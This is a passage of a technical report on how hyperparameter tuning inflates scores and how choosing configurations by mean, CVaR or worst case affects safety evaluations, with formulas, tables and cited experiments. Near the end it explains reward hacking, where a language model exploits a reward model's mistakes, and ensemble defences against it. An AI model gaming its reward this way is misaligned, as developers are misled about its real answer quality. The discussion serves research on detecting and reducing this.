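| 10 | 0.945 | 0.926 | 0.907 |
| 20 | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.914 |
| 100 | 0.974 | 0.943 | 0.926 |

With three seeds and α = 10%, the lower quantile and CVaR both equal the minimum, so tuning inflates all three equally. In general, tuning inflates noisier selection criteria more. With many seeds and normally distributed scores, CVaR at 5% has a standard error about 2.5 times that of the mean, so choosing by CVaR would inflate it about 2.5 times as much as choosing by the mean would inflate the mean.

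Choosing a configuration by one summary and reporting another doesn't remove the inflation if both summaries come from the same runs. If the developer picks the configuration with the best three-seed mean and then reports its worst seed's score, that score averages 0.901 instead of the 0.875 that fresh seeds would give.

A standard deviation of 0.03 is probably too high for some safety scores, because two seeds would then differ by 0.034 on average, more than the largest gap in unsafe answers between seeds in *Safety for Whom?*. It is more realistic for refusals of harmless requests, which varied more. The inflation is proportional to the noise, so with a standard deviation of 0.01, the median winner of ten single-seed tests would score 0.915.

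Real differences between configurations also reduce the inflation. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for normally distributed scores:

average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are configurations, which is 1.54 for ten. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise is still 0.03, h² is 0.74 and σ is 0.058. The winner's true score is then about 0.066 above the average configuration's, and its measured score is about 0.024 too high.

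### Expected performance by tuning budget

The same distribution of the maximum shows how much a result depends on the number of attempts. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers publish expected validation performance, the best score that someone could expect after n random trials. (Validation data are the test cases used for choosing a configuration.) With the scores from B trials in ascending order, v₁ ≤ … ≤ v_B, their estimate is:

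expected best of n = sum over i of vᵢ × [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ ]

The bracket is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random, with replacement, from the B results. The estimate equals the mean at n = 1 and approaches the highest score as n grows. For Method A's 20 configurations, it rises from 0.931 at one trial to 0.984 at two and 0.990 at four, so the failing configurations soon have little effect on the estimate. Method B's estimate stays at 0.92 throughout.

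The ranking of two methods can reverse as the tuning budget grows. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of a simple statistical model and a neural network that judged the sentiment of film reviews. The simple model had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network did better with more. Another experiment compared three ways of representing words, and each was best at some budget between under two hours and ten days. These results concern task performance, but a safety method that needs 50 trials to work well would similarly do worse for a customer who can run only five.

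In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the estimate is too low on average, because it can draw the same result more than once and a repeat cannot raise the maximum. They proposed drawing without repetition, which removes the bias. With B = n = 20, their estimate is the highest observed score, while the original gives that score only 64% of the weight. In one simulation with 25 trials, the original estimate ranked two neural networks wrongly on average. They also found that 95% bootstrap confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at n = 20.

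Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, who had proposed the original estimate, then compared it with Tang's unbiased version and a third one in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). The unbiased estimate varied most between samples, and the original had the smallest mean squared error. In simulated searches of 15 to 30 trials, using the unbiased estimate also led to choosing the worse of two models more often. The researchers therefore recommend the original. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that don't assume a particular shape for the score distribution. The bands are exact for the median best score if scores are continuous, and conservative for the mean.

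None of these estimates removes tuning luck, because they all describe the best measured score. In the example of ten equal configurations, the true curve of expected validation performance rises from 0.90 to 0.946, even though tuning cannot improve true performance. The bias that Tang and colleagues found is a different error, and there is no reason to expect it to cancel tuning luck.

### Overstatement in practice

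Most measurements of tuning luck come from task performance, and the overstatement depends heavily on the number of test items. Hu and Tang let small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, keeping each new version that scored better on a fixed set of items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 unused items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

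The measured gains can be entirely false. When a newer model started from instructions that were already good, the 16-item tests showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on unused items changed by −2.2 and 0.0. GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, also overstated gains in its validation scores. With 16 items, it measured a gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting task where the real gain was 19.2.

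The problem is smaller in large public comparisons. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that luck added between 0.09 and 3.86 points to the top scores on 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests 173 systems on 500 programming tasks, the two leaders scored 79.2%, about 0.9 points too high. When a new system took the lead in 2025, the median improvement was 0.8 points.

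Luck during tuning can also lead to choosing a worse configuration. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs, leaving out runs in which tuning had almost nothing to gain. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final choice did as well on new data as any configuration that had led earlier in the run. In about 10%, it did worse than the default or the first configuration tried.

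### What each way of reporting hides

A developer can report only the best configuration found by tuning, summarise every configuration tried, or tune separately for each product and summarise the tuned scores, and each practice leaves out different information.

Reporting only the winner hides the number of attempts and every failure. Method A would appear as 0.99, with no sign of the two configurations that score 0.40. A retested score for the winner is useful to customers who will run exactly that configuration, but it doesn't measure performance in other settings.

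The winner's score also doesn't show what someone else would get by repeating the tuning. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate question, which is how well the configuration a tuner returns for a given budget would perform on new data, on average. In the paper's tests on mathematics and law questions, the winner's score was on average 1 to 3 points above the reference. However, the reference weights the shortlisted configurations almost equally, so part of the gap may be a real benefit of choosing the best one.

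Summarising every configuration tried makes failures visible, but the result depends on where the developer searched. Automated tuners often concentrate on promising settings, so their trials may include dozens of variations on one good configuration. These variations can raise every summary except the minimum, just as adding easy configurations can.

A developer can also narrow the search range after seeing the results. If both of Method A's failing configurations use a high learning rate, removing that rate raises the mean from 0.931 to 0.99 and the other three summaries from 0.40 to 0.99. This is reasonable if nobody can use the excluded rate, but misleading if customers can still choose it.

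Narrowing the range raises scores even when the poor results were only noise. Suppose the developer tests the ten equally good configurations once each and drops the five with the lowest scores. The expected mean rises from 0.90 to 0.922, and the expected minimum from 0.854 to 0.904. A reader who sees only the final range cannot detect this.

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed that the range of settings searched can reverse a conclusion. They compared methods for training an image classifier. Adam, a widely used method, did worse than simpler ones when they tuned only the learning rate, but equally well when they also tuned another of its settings. Statistical significance didn't reveal the problem, because each result was sound for the range it covered.

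Tuning a method separately in each setting hides how much it relies on tuning. It also inflates the minimum across settings, because each setting's score is the highest of several noisy scores. Suppose a developer has five products, picks the best of ten configurations for each from single runs, and every true score is 0.90. The lowest of the five selected scores has a median of 0.927. If the developer had run one configuration per product without tuning, the lowest score would have had a median of 0.866.

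### Settings, seeds and rankings in JumpStart

The effect of tuning on comparisons is clearest in very large experiments. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies (programs that control simulated robots or play Atari games). They used ten algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour, on 114 datasets. The tasks measure control and do not test safety.

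Results varied more across hyperparameters than across seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm-dataset pairs, and in 83% after excluding outlying configurations. Among the best quarter of configurations, hyperparameters and seeds mattered about equally. So a bad score usually reflects a real problem with the configuration, but the order of the best few depends largely on luck. If safety scores behave the same way, a developer should trust a very low score from a single run more than a narrow lead over other configurations.

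In the robot and navigation tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 of about 200 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. In the Atari games, the ranking became fairly stable within 10 to 25 trials, while the best score kept improving. A plateau in the best score is therefore not enough to show that a comparison is reliable.

Omi and colleagues also checked whether their search ranges were too narrow. Better settings might have lain outside a range if the best 10% of trials had been near its edge much more often than the rest, but the median difference was only 0.1 percentage points. A safety evaluator could run the same check on the worst trials. If the lowest scores cluster at the highest permitted temperature, for example, higher temperatures may be worse still.

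### Measuring reliance on tuning

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much an algorithm gains from separate tuning in each environment:

sensitivity = average of the best scores in each environment − best average score of any single configuration

Suppose Method H has two configurations and a developer wants to use it in two products.

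| Configuration | Chat product | Coding agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

H averages (0.98 + 0.96)/2 = 0.97 with separate tuning and 0.89 with one shared configuration, so its sensitivity is 0.08. Method B scores 0.92 in every configuration, so its sensitivity is zero. H is better for a developer who can tune each product, and B is better for one who has to ship the same settings everywhere.

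Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO, a common learning algorithm, and several variants that rescale its inputs or internal signals. They tested 625 configurations on five simulated robots, with 200 runs each. Every variant that rescaled the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than usual, raised both tuned performance and sensitivity, although some researchers had expected such rescaling to make PPO easier to tune. For two of these variants, sensitivity increased more than performance. Some improvements in published algorithms may therefore come from a greater reliance on tuning.

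Adding easy environments can make an algorithm look less sensitive on this measure. If H's developer adds two products in which both configurations score 0.99, H's measured sensitivity falls from 0.08 to 0.04. Adkins and colleagues rescale the scores within each environment, which partly counteracts this. They also excluded configurations that diverged in more than 10% of runs and averaged only the successful runs of the others. A safety evaluator who did this would discard failures that a safety claim has to cover.

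Noise also inflates the measure, because tuning separately for each environment gives more opportunities to select a configuration that scored well by chance. If ten equally good configurations were each run once in each of five environments, noise of 0.03 per run would produce an apparent sensitivity of about 0.026, although the true value is zero. With 200 runs each, the apparent sensitivity would fall to about 0.002.

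### Remedies for tuning luck

The simplest remedy is to choose a configuration and then measure it again. The claim determines what must be new in the retest. If the developer will ship the winning trained model, the retest needs new prompts and new sampling seeds. It can keep the training seed, because any benefit from a lucky seed ships with the model. If the claim is that the training recipe works, the retest also needs new training seeds. In the example of ten equal configurations, a retest of the winner would average 0.90 however the developer had chosen it.

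A small retest removes the average bias but can still be imprecise. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items not used in the selection. This reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points and took about a tenth as many evaluations as the tuning. Confirming a choice on separate items does not necessarily improve it, however. When Hu and Tang split 16 items in half, chose on one half and required confirmation on the other, final accuracy was no better than when they kept whatever scored higher.

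The developer can use the fresh results only once. If the winner does poorly on the retest and the developer moves on to the runner-up, the retest has become part of the selection. The developer can also allow for several attempts by correcting for multiple tests, as Redline does when it certifies configurations.

If no fresh test items are available, resampling can estimate how much luck inflates the winner's score. Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw a smaller sample of m tasks from the original N and rank the systems again. They record how far the winner's score in each sample exceeds its score on all N tasks, average these differences and multiply by √(m/N). When they chose a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and checked it on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. A safety evaluator could resample prompts in the same way,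 but this would not correct for a lucky training seed.

Retesting with fresh seeds also doesn't measure whether a configuration works outside the settings used for tuning. A developer who adjusts a filter until it works well with three scaffolds should test it with a fourth that wasn't used for tuning. The same applies to temperatures and system prompts. The retest should include settings that customers are likely to use, because a held-out scaffold that closely resembles the other three would be an easy test.

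Comparisons between methods need equal tuning budgets. If two methods both have a true score of 0.90 and the noise is 0.03, the best score from 20 configurations of one will beat a single score from the other by 0.056 on average. Giving both methods 20 trials removes this advantage if they are equally noisy. A noisier method still gains more from 20 trials, so each method's best configuration needs a retest even when the budgets are equal.

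Giving every method identical settings does not tune them equally. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared safety-training datasets under uniform settings. A Llama model scored 82.3 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer harmless requests after training on the paper's own 2,400 examples, and 79.4 after training on a set of 262,000. Training settings that suit 2,400 examples may not suit 262,000, so tuning separately for each dataset with equal budgets could widen or narrow the gap.

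Disclosure lets readers judge how much the tuning contributed. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues ask researchers to publish the search method, the ranges, the number of trials and the validation results, but none of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference reported everything on their list. Cooper and colleagues want a full log of each search, including its seeds and code. They also designed a form of random search that can't lead to contradictory conclusions within a fixed computing budget, though the conclusion may still be false. With a full log, readers can calculate a mean, CVaR or minimum, but they also need to know whether the developer set the search range before seeing any results.

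## Experiments that choose configurations by mean, tail or minimum

Retesting the chosen configuration removes tuning luck from its score, but the developer may still have chosen the wrong one. The choice depends on the selection criterion, which is the summary that a tuner maximises. In the *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark*, Patterson and colleagues compare four learning rates for DQN on Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. A rate of about 0.002 has the best average over many runs, 0.001 has the best single result, and 0.008 has the best worst case.

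A developer who tunes for a cautious summary hopes that the chosen configuration will also perform well in new settings. Several experiments bear on whether it does, but they measure classifier accuracy, rewards in simulated tasks, database speed and delivery-route quality rather than AI safety. They summarise results across groups of images, environments, machines, problem instances or domains, where a safety evaluation would use scaffolds and system prompts.

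### The same groups in tuning and testing

An image classifier can do well on average and badly on a small group of pictures, such as water birds photographed on land. *Just Train Twice* (2021) tested three methods meant to help the worst group. On two image collections, worst-group accuracy fell steeply when the researchers tuned for average accuracy instead. Tuning for the average typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on complex models. One of the three methods minimises a CVaR during training, but this did not make up for tuning by the average. *Change is Hard* (2023) cites an earlier finding that worst-group accuracy fell by more than 20% when researchers selected models by average accuracy.

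This advantage can disappear when data are scarce. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *ShakyPrepend*, simulated a task in which the settings that lower the total loss tend to raise the loss of the worst group. With 26,000 training points, tuning by either criterion generally gave the best result on that criterion. With 260, tuning by worst-group loss became unreliable, and for one learning method it produced a higher worst-group loss than tuning by total loss did. The measured loss of a small group is noisy, so tuning by it may select settings that did well by chance. They advise tuning for the measure that matters when validation data are plentiful, and for total loss otherwise.

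Averaging the few worst groups can be a compromise between the mean and the minimum. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) used pictures of textures redrawn in different artistic styles, where each pairing of texture and style is a group. They tuned by overall accuracy, by accuracy on the worst group or by average accuracy on the three worst groups, and then measured worst-group accuracy on new pictures. With 16 groups or more, tuning by the average of the three worst did best. With 64 groups, even tuning by overall accuracy did slightly better than tuning by the worst group.

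The average accuracy of the three worst groups is a CVaR with a tail fraction of 19% for 16 groups and about 5% for 64. With many groups, the lowest accuracy can be close to zero under almost any settings, so the tuner can't use it to tell which settings are better. The three-group average still changes when the second- or third-worst group improves.

### One configuration for six environments

Patterson and colleagues chose a single configuration of each algorithm for six simulated tasks. They converted the scores in each environment to percentiles, so a score of 0.25 meant beating a quarter of all results there, and picked the configuration with the highest average. In a variation, they picked the configuration with the highest score in its worst environment.

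Across 10,000 simulated studies, choosing by the worst environment gave less variable conclusions than choosing by the mean. Patterson and colleagues call the difference slight in one passage and large in another. Choosing by the worst environment could hardly have improved the ranking of the algorithms, because choosing by the mean, with only three runs per setting, already ranked them correctly in every study.

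The drawback of choosing by the minimum was that one hard environment could dictate the choice. Cartpole was the worst environment for many configurations of DQN, and Mountain Car was the worst for DeepQ, a close relative. These two tasks probably decided most of the choices, while results in Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing, remained highly variable. Improving DQN on Acrobot, another of the six tasks, would not have affected the choice. A developer who tunes a safety method by its minimum across scaffolds could similarly end up tuning only for one scaffold where no setting works well.

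This experiment used the same six environments for tuning and testing. Patterson and colleagues also tuned on two random environments and tested on all six, but chose settings only by the mean. With three runs per setting, about 40% of the simulated studies ranked the algorithms correctly. DQN's score in Lunar Lander could fall almost anywhere between 0.05 and 0.98, depending on the environments and runs used to choose its settings.

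### New machines

Cloud software can run at different speeds on supposedly identical machines. In *TUNA*, Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis (2025) ran 30 automated searches for good settings of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, each on one machine. They then ran the best configuration from each search on new machines, where 13 of the 30 were unstable and some made the database lose more than 70% of its speed. The cause was a query that the database could run in two ways. It estimated that both would take about the same time, but one took about a hundred times as long, and small differences between machines were enough to change which one it used.

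The TUNA system tests promising configurations on more and more machines, up to ten. After correcting the results for noise, it passes the lowest result to the tuner, because a mean or median could hide a machine on which the configuration does badly. If the gap between the fastest and slowest machine is more than 30% of the average speed, TUNA also halves the configuration's score.

Freischuetz and colleagues tested the chosen configurations on ten new machines. On a standard set of database transactions, TUNA's configurations averaged 1,925 transactions per second with a standard deviation of 69, compared with 1,989 and 206 for configurations tuned on a single machine. On Redis, another database, three of the configurations from single-machine tuning crashed in about 30% of tests. None of TUNA's crashed, but their response times were 4.3% longer.

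This is only weak evidence for the minimum, because the comparison is between ten machines and one, and nobody tuned by the mean over ten machines. A further test suggests that much of the stability came from the penalty for uneven results. When Freischuetz and colleagues removed the penalty, the average speed rose from 2,572 to 2,810 transactions per second, but the standard deviation rose from 55 to 551. TUNA apparently still used the minimum in that test, so the minimum alone did not keep unstable settings out.

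### New problem instances

The cleanest comparison is in *CVaR-RMD* (Cui and Niu, 2026), which used the language model GPT-4o to write and revise programs for three tasks: packing items into bins, planning delivery routes and scheduling factory jobs. In each round, the search runs every program on the same 64 problem instances, ranks the programs and has GPT-4o revise the best ones. A program that crashes, runs out of time or returns an invalid answer gets a large fixed loss.

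The researchers tried several ways of ranking the programs, with the same search budget for each. The table gives the results on new instances, averaged over the three tasks. Lower numbers are better, so the largest loss corresponds to the minimum of a safety score.

| Selection criterion | Mean loss | CVaR, worst tenth | Largest loss | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.47 | 10.03 | 15.72 | 2.3% |
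| Mean plus standard deviation | 6.44 | 9.70 | 15.12 | 1.7% |
| Quantile | 6.49 | 9.71 | 14.98 | 1.6% |
| Largest loss | 6.61 | 9.62 | 14.32 | 1.3% |
| CVaR | 6.45 | 9.50 | 14.55 | 1.4% |

Replacing CVaR with the mean raised the failure rate from 1.4% to 2.3%. Every cautious criterion led to fewer failures than the mean, and most had almost no effect on the average loss. The exception was choosing by the largest loss, which gave the fewest failures but the worst average loss.

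Programs chosen by CVaR also did better on instances larger than any in the search, where 2.0% of their runs failed, compared with 3.5% for programs chosen by the mean. On public collections of problems not used in the search, the CVaR of their losses was 6.3% to 9.0% lower. Cui and Niu limit their claim to new instances of the same three tasks.

The usefulness of a tail criterion also depends on the amount of data. The search normally keeps a program's results from earlier rounds until it has at least 512, so the worst tenth contains about 51 results. When the search used only the latest 64, the worst tenth contained about six, and the failure rate rose to 2.7%. With so few results, CVaR was a worse criterion than a mean taken over many more. Reducing the tail fraction to 5% didn't help either. The failure rate was 1.5%, and the mean loss rose to 6.57.

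### New domains

A harder test is whether the chosen configuration works in a domain that contributed no data to the tuning. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, compared two ways of tuning for this. Pooled validation trains a model on all the available domains and tests it on unused examples from the same domains. Leave-one-out validation trains on all but one of the domains, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. Leave-one-out validation is closer to the real task, and it gives a separate score for each domain, which allows a cautious summary.

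In the first experiment, the domains were four kinds of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and reviews of four kinds of product. Each domain took a turn as the new one while the other three served for tuning. Every search tried 100 configurations, and Zaveri repeated it ten times. The cautious criterion was:

criterion = ½ × mean of the three left-out scores + ½ × lowest of the three

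Compared with pooled validation, the cautious criterion changed accuracy in the new domain by −0.121 percentage points on pictures (95% interval −1.025 to 0.828) and by −0.344 points on reviews (−0.651 to −0.045), where it did worse in nine of the ten repetitions. It barely helped in the worst new domain, where accuracy rose from 52.9% to 53.0% on pictures and stayed at 79.9% on reviews. Giving the mean three quarters of the weight changed the results to +0.310 points on pictures and −0.408 on reviews, but only the loss on reviews was clearly different from zero.

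For the second experiment, Zaveri designed a new rule using two collections of images and fixed it before running any tests on two others. One contains wild animals photographed at four camera locations, and the other shows the rear seats of ten car models. The rule chooses among 64 configurations:

1. Rank all 64 by pooled validation and keep the best 16.
2. For each of the 16, take the mean of the left-out scores and subtract their standard deviation. Average the result over three training seeds.
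3. Choose the configuration with the highest result.

Over the 14 new domains, the rule gained 0.097 points on average compared with pooled validation, with an interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It did better in five domains and worse in nine. Results ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points in one car. The average gives the two collections equal weight, and giving all 14 domains equal weight instead would turn the gain into a loss of about 0.05 points.

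In all 14 cases, the chosen configuration had a better cautious score on the tuning domains than the one selected by pooled validation. Only five of these improvements carried over to the new domain.

The result does not show that the two rules are equally good. Showing that would require deciding in advance which differences are too small to matter, then finding that the whole interval lies within that margin. Zaveri set no margin, and the interval runs from a loss of two thirds of a point to a gain of nearly one. The interval also reflects only the variation between domains in two collections. The result does not show that cautious tuning fails in general either, because Zaveri tested one fixed rule with one pretrained network and a short, 200-step training run, and the interval includes gains that some developers would want.

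The comparison also changes two things at once, because the cautious rule uses a different summary and a different kind of test. Leave-one-out models train on one domain fewer than the final model, so the settings that suit them may not suit it. Zaveri's results for the two collections used to design the rule allow the effects to be separated. Choosing by the mean of the left-out scores gave a configuration that was on average 2.06 points below the best of the 64. Subtracting the standard deviation reduced the gap to 1.16 points, and pooled validation gave a gap of 0.94. The cautious summary did better than the plain mean on the same left-out scores, so the problem may lie in the leave-one-out test. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from eight domains and Zaveri had used the same results to design the rule.

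### Possible reasons for the split

No experiment has compared all these designs directly, so any explanation of their different results is inference.

| Study | Summary taken over | Tested on | Effect of the cautious criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mussard and colleagues | Groups of images | Same groups | Better with the three worst groups than with the single worst |
| Zhang and colleagues | Groups in simulated data | Same groups | Better with much data, unreliable with little |
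| Patterson and colleagues | Simulated environments | Same environments | Less variable conclusions |
| Freischuetz and colleagues | Cloud machines | New machines | Steadier speed, but no comparison with the mean |
| Cui and Niu | Problem instances | New and larger instances | Fewer failures |
| Zaveri | Domains | New domains | No reliable gain |

Cautious tuning may work better when the new settings resemble the old ones. If a database configuration works on ten machines, an eleventh will probably vary in the same ways, while a classifier that works on photographs, paintings and cartoons may need something else for sketches. However, Cui and Niu's improvement was at least as large on public problem collections as on instances from their own generators, so a moderate change of source didn't remove the benefit.

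Noise is another likely reason. In Zaveri's first experiment, the minimum was the lowest of three scores, each from a single training run, while Cui and Niu's CVaR usually averaged about 51 results. In the second experiment, changing only the training seed typically moved a configuration's accuracy by about 2.3 points for the camera locations and 1.2 for the cars, far more than the average gain. But noise can't easily explain why the rule did worse on the cars, where it had nine tuning domains instead of three and accuracy varied less between seeds.

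The size of the avoidable failures probably matters too. Some PostgreSQL settings lost most of their speed on a new machine, and some programs in Cui and Niu's search crashed, so a cautious criterion could remove severe failures. In Zaveri's experiments, pooled validation already picked configurations within about a point of the best on average. If none of the leading configurations fails severely, a cautious criterion can help only a little and can still choose badly because of noise.

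### The nearest experiments on safety methods

No published experiment appears to have tuned a safety method once by its mean and once by a cautious summary, then compared the two resulting versions in new settings. The closest work concerns reward models, which predict how people would rate an AI system's answers. Developers train language models to earn high predicted ratings, but a model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking. One defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores for each answer cautiously.

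*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 that compared the mean of several reward models' scores, the lowest score, and a mean with a penalty for disagreement. Using the lowest score or the penalised mean could substantially reduce the exploitation of errors, particularly when the human ratings contained mistakes. In other experiments, a group of reward models worked better when the models had different seeds from the start of pretraining, not only in the final stage of training. Models that share most of their training may make the same errors, so even their lowest score can be too high. A minimum over several scaffolds with a common weakness would have the same problem.

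Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three combinations from one formula:

combined score = −β × log( average of e^(−r/β) )

Here r is the score from one reward model, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. The formula approaches the mean when β is large and the lowest score when β is near zero. If two reward models give scores of 1 and 0, the combined score is 0.49 at β = 10, 0.38 at β = 1 and 0.07 at β = 0.1. β therefore plays a similar role to the tail fraction in CVaR. But these summaries combine several judgements of a single answer during training, so they don't show which configuration of a finished safety method a developer should choose.

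In a fairly simple direct trial, a developer could score 60 configurations of one safety method under the same ten scaffolds, then pick one by its mean score, one by the average of its three worst scaffolds and one by its minimum. The developer would then test the chosen configurations under new scaffolds, with fresh prompts and seeds. Because every criterion would use the same scores, any consistent difference between the chosen configurations would come from the summary alone, unlike in Zaveri's experiments or TUNA's. If half of the new scaffolds resembled the old ones and half did not, the trial would also show how much resemblance matters. Repeating the selection with a tenth of the prompts would show how much noise matters.
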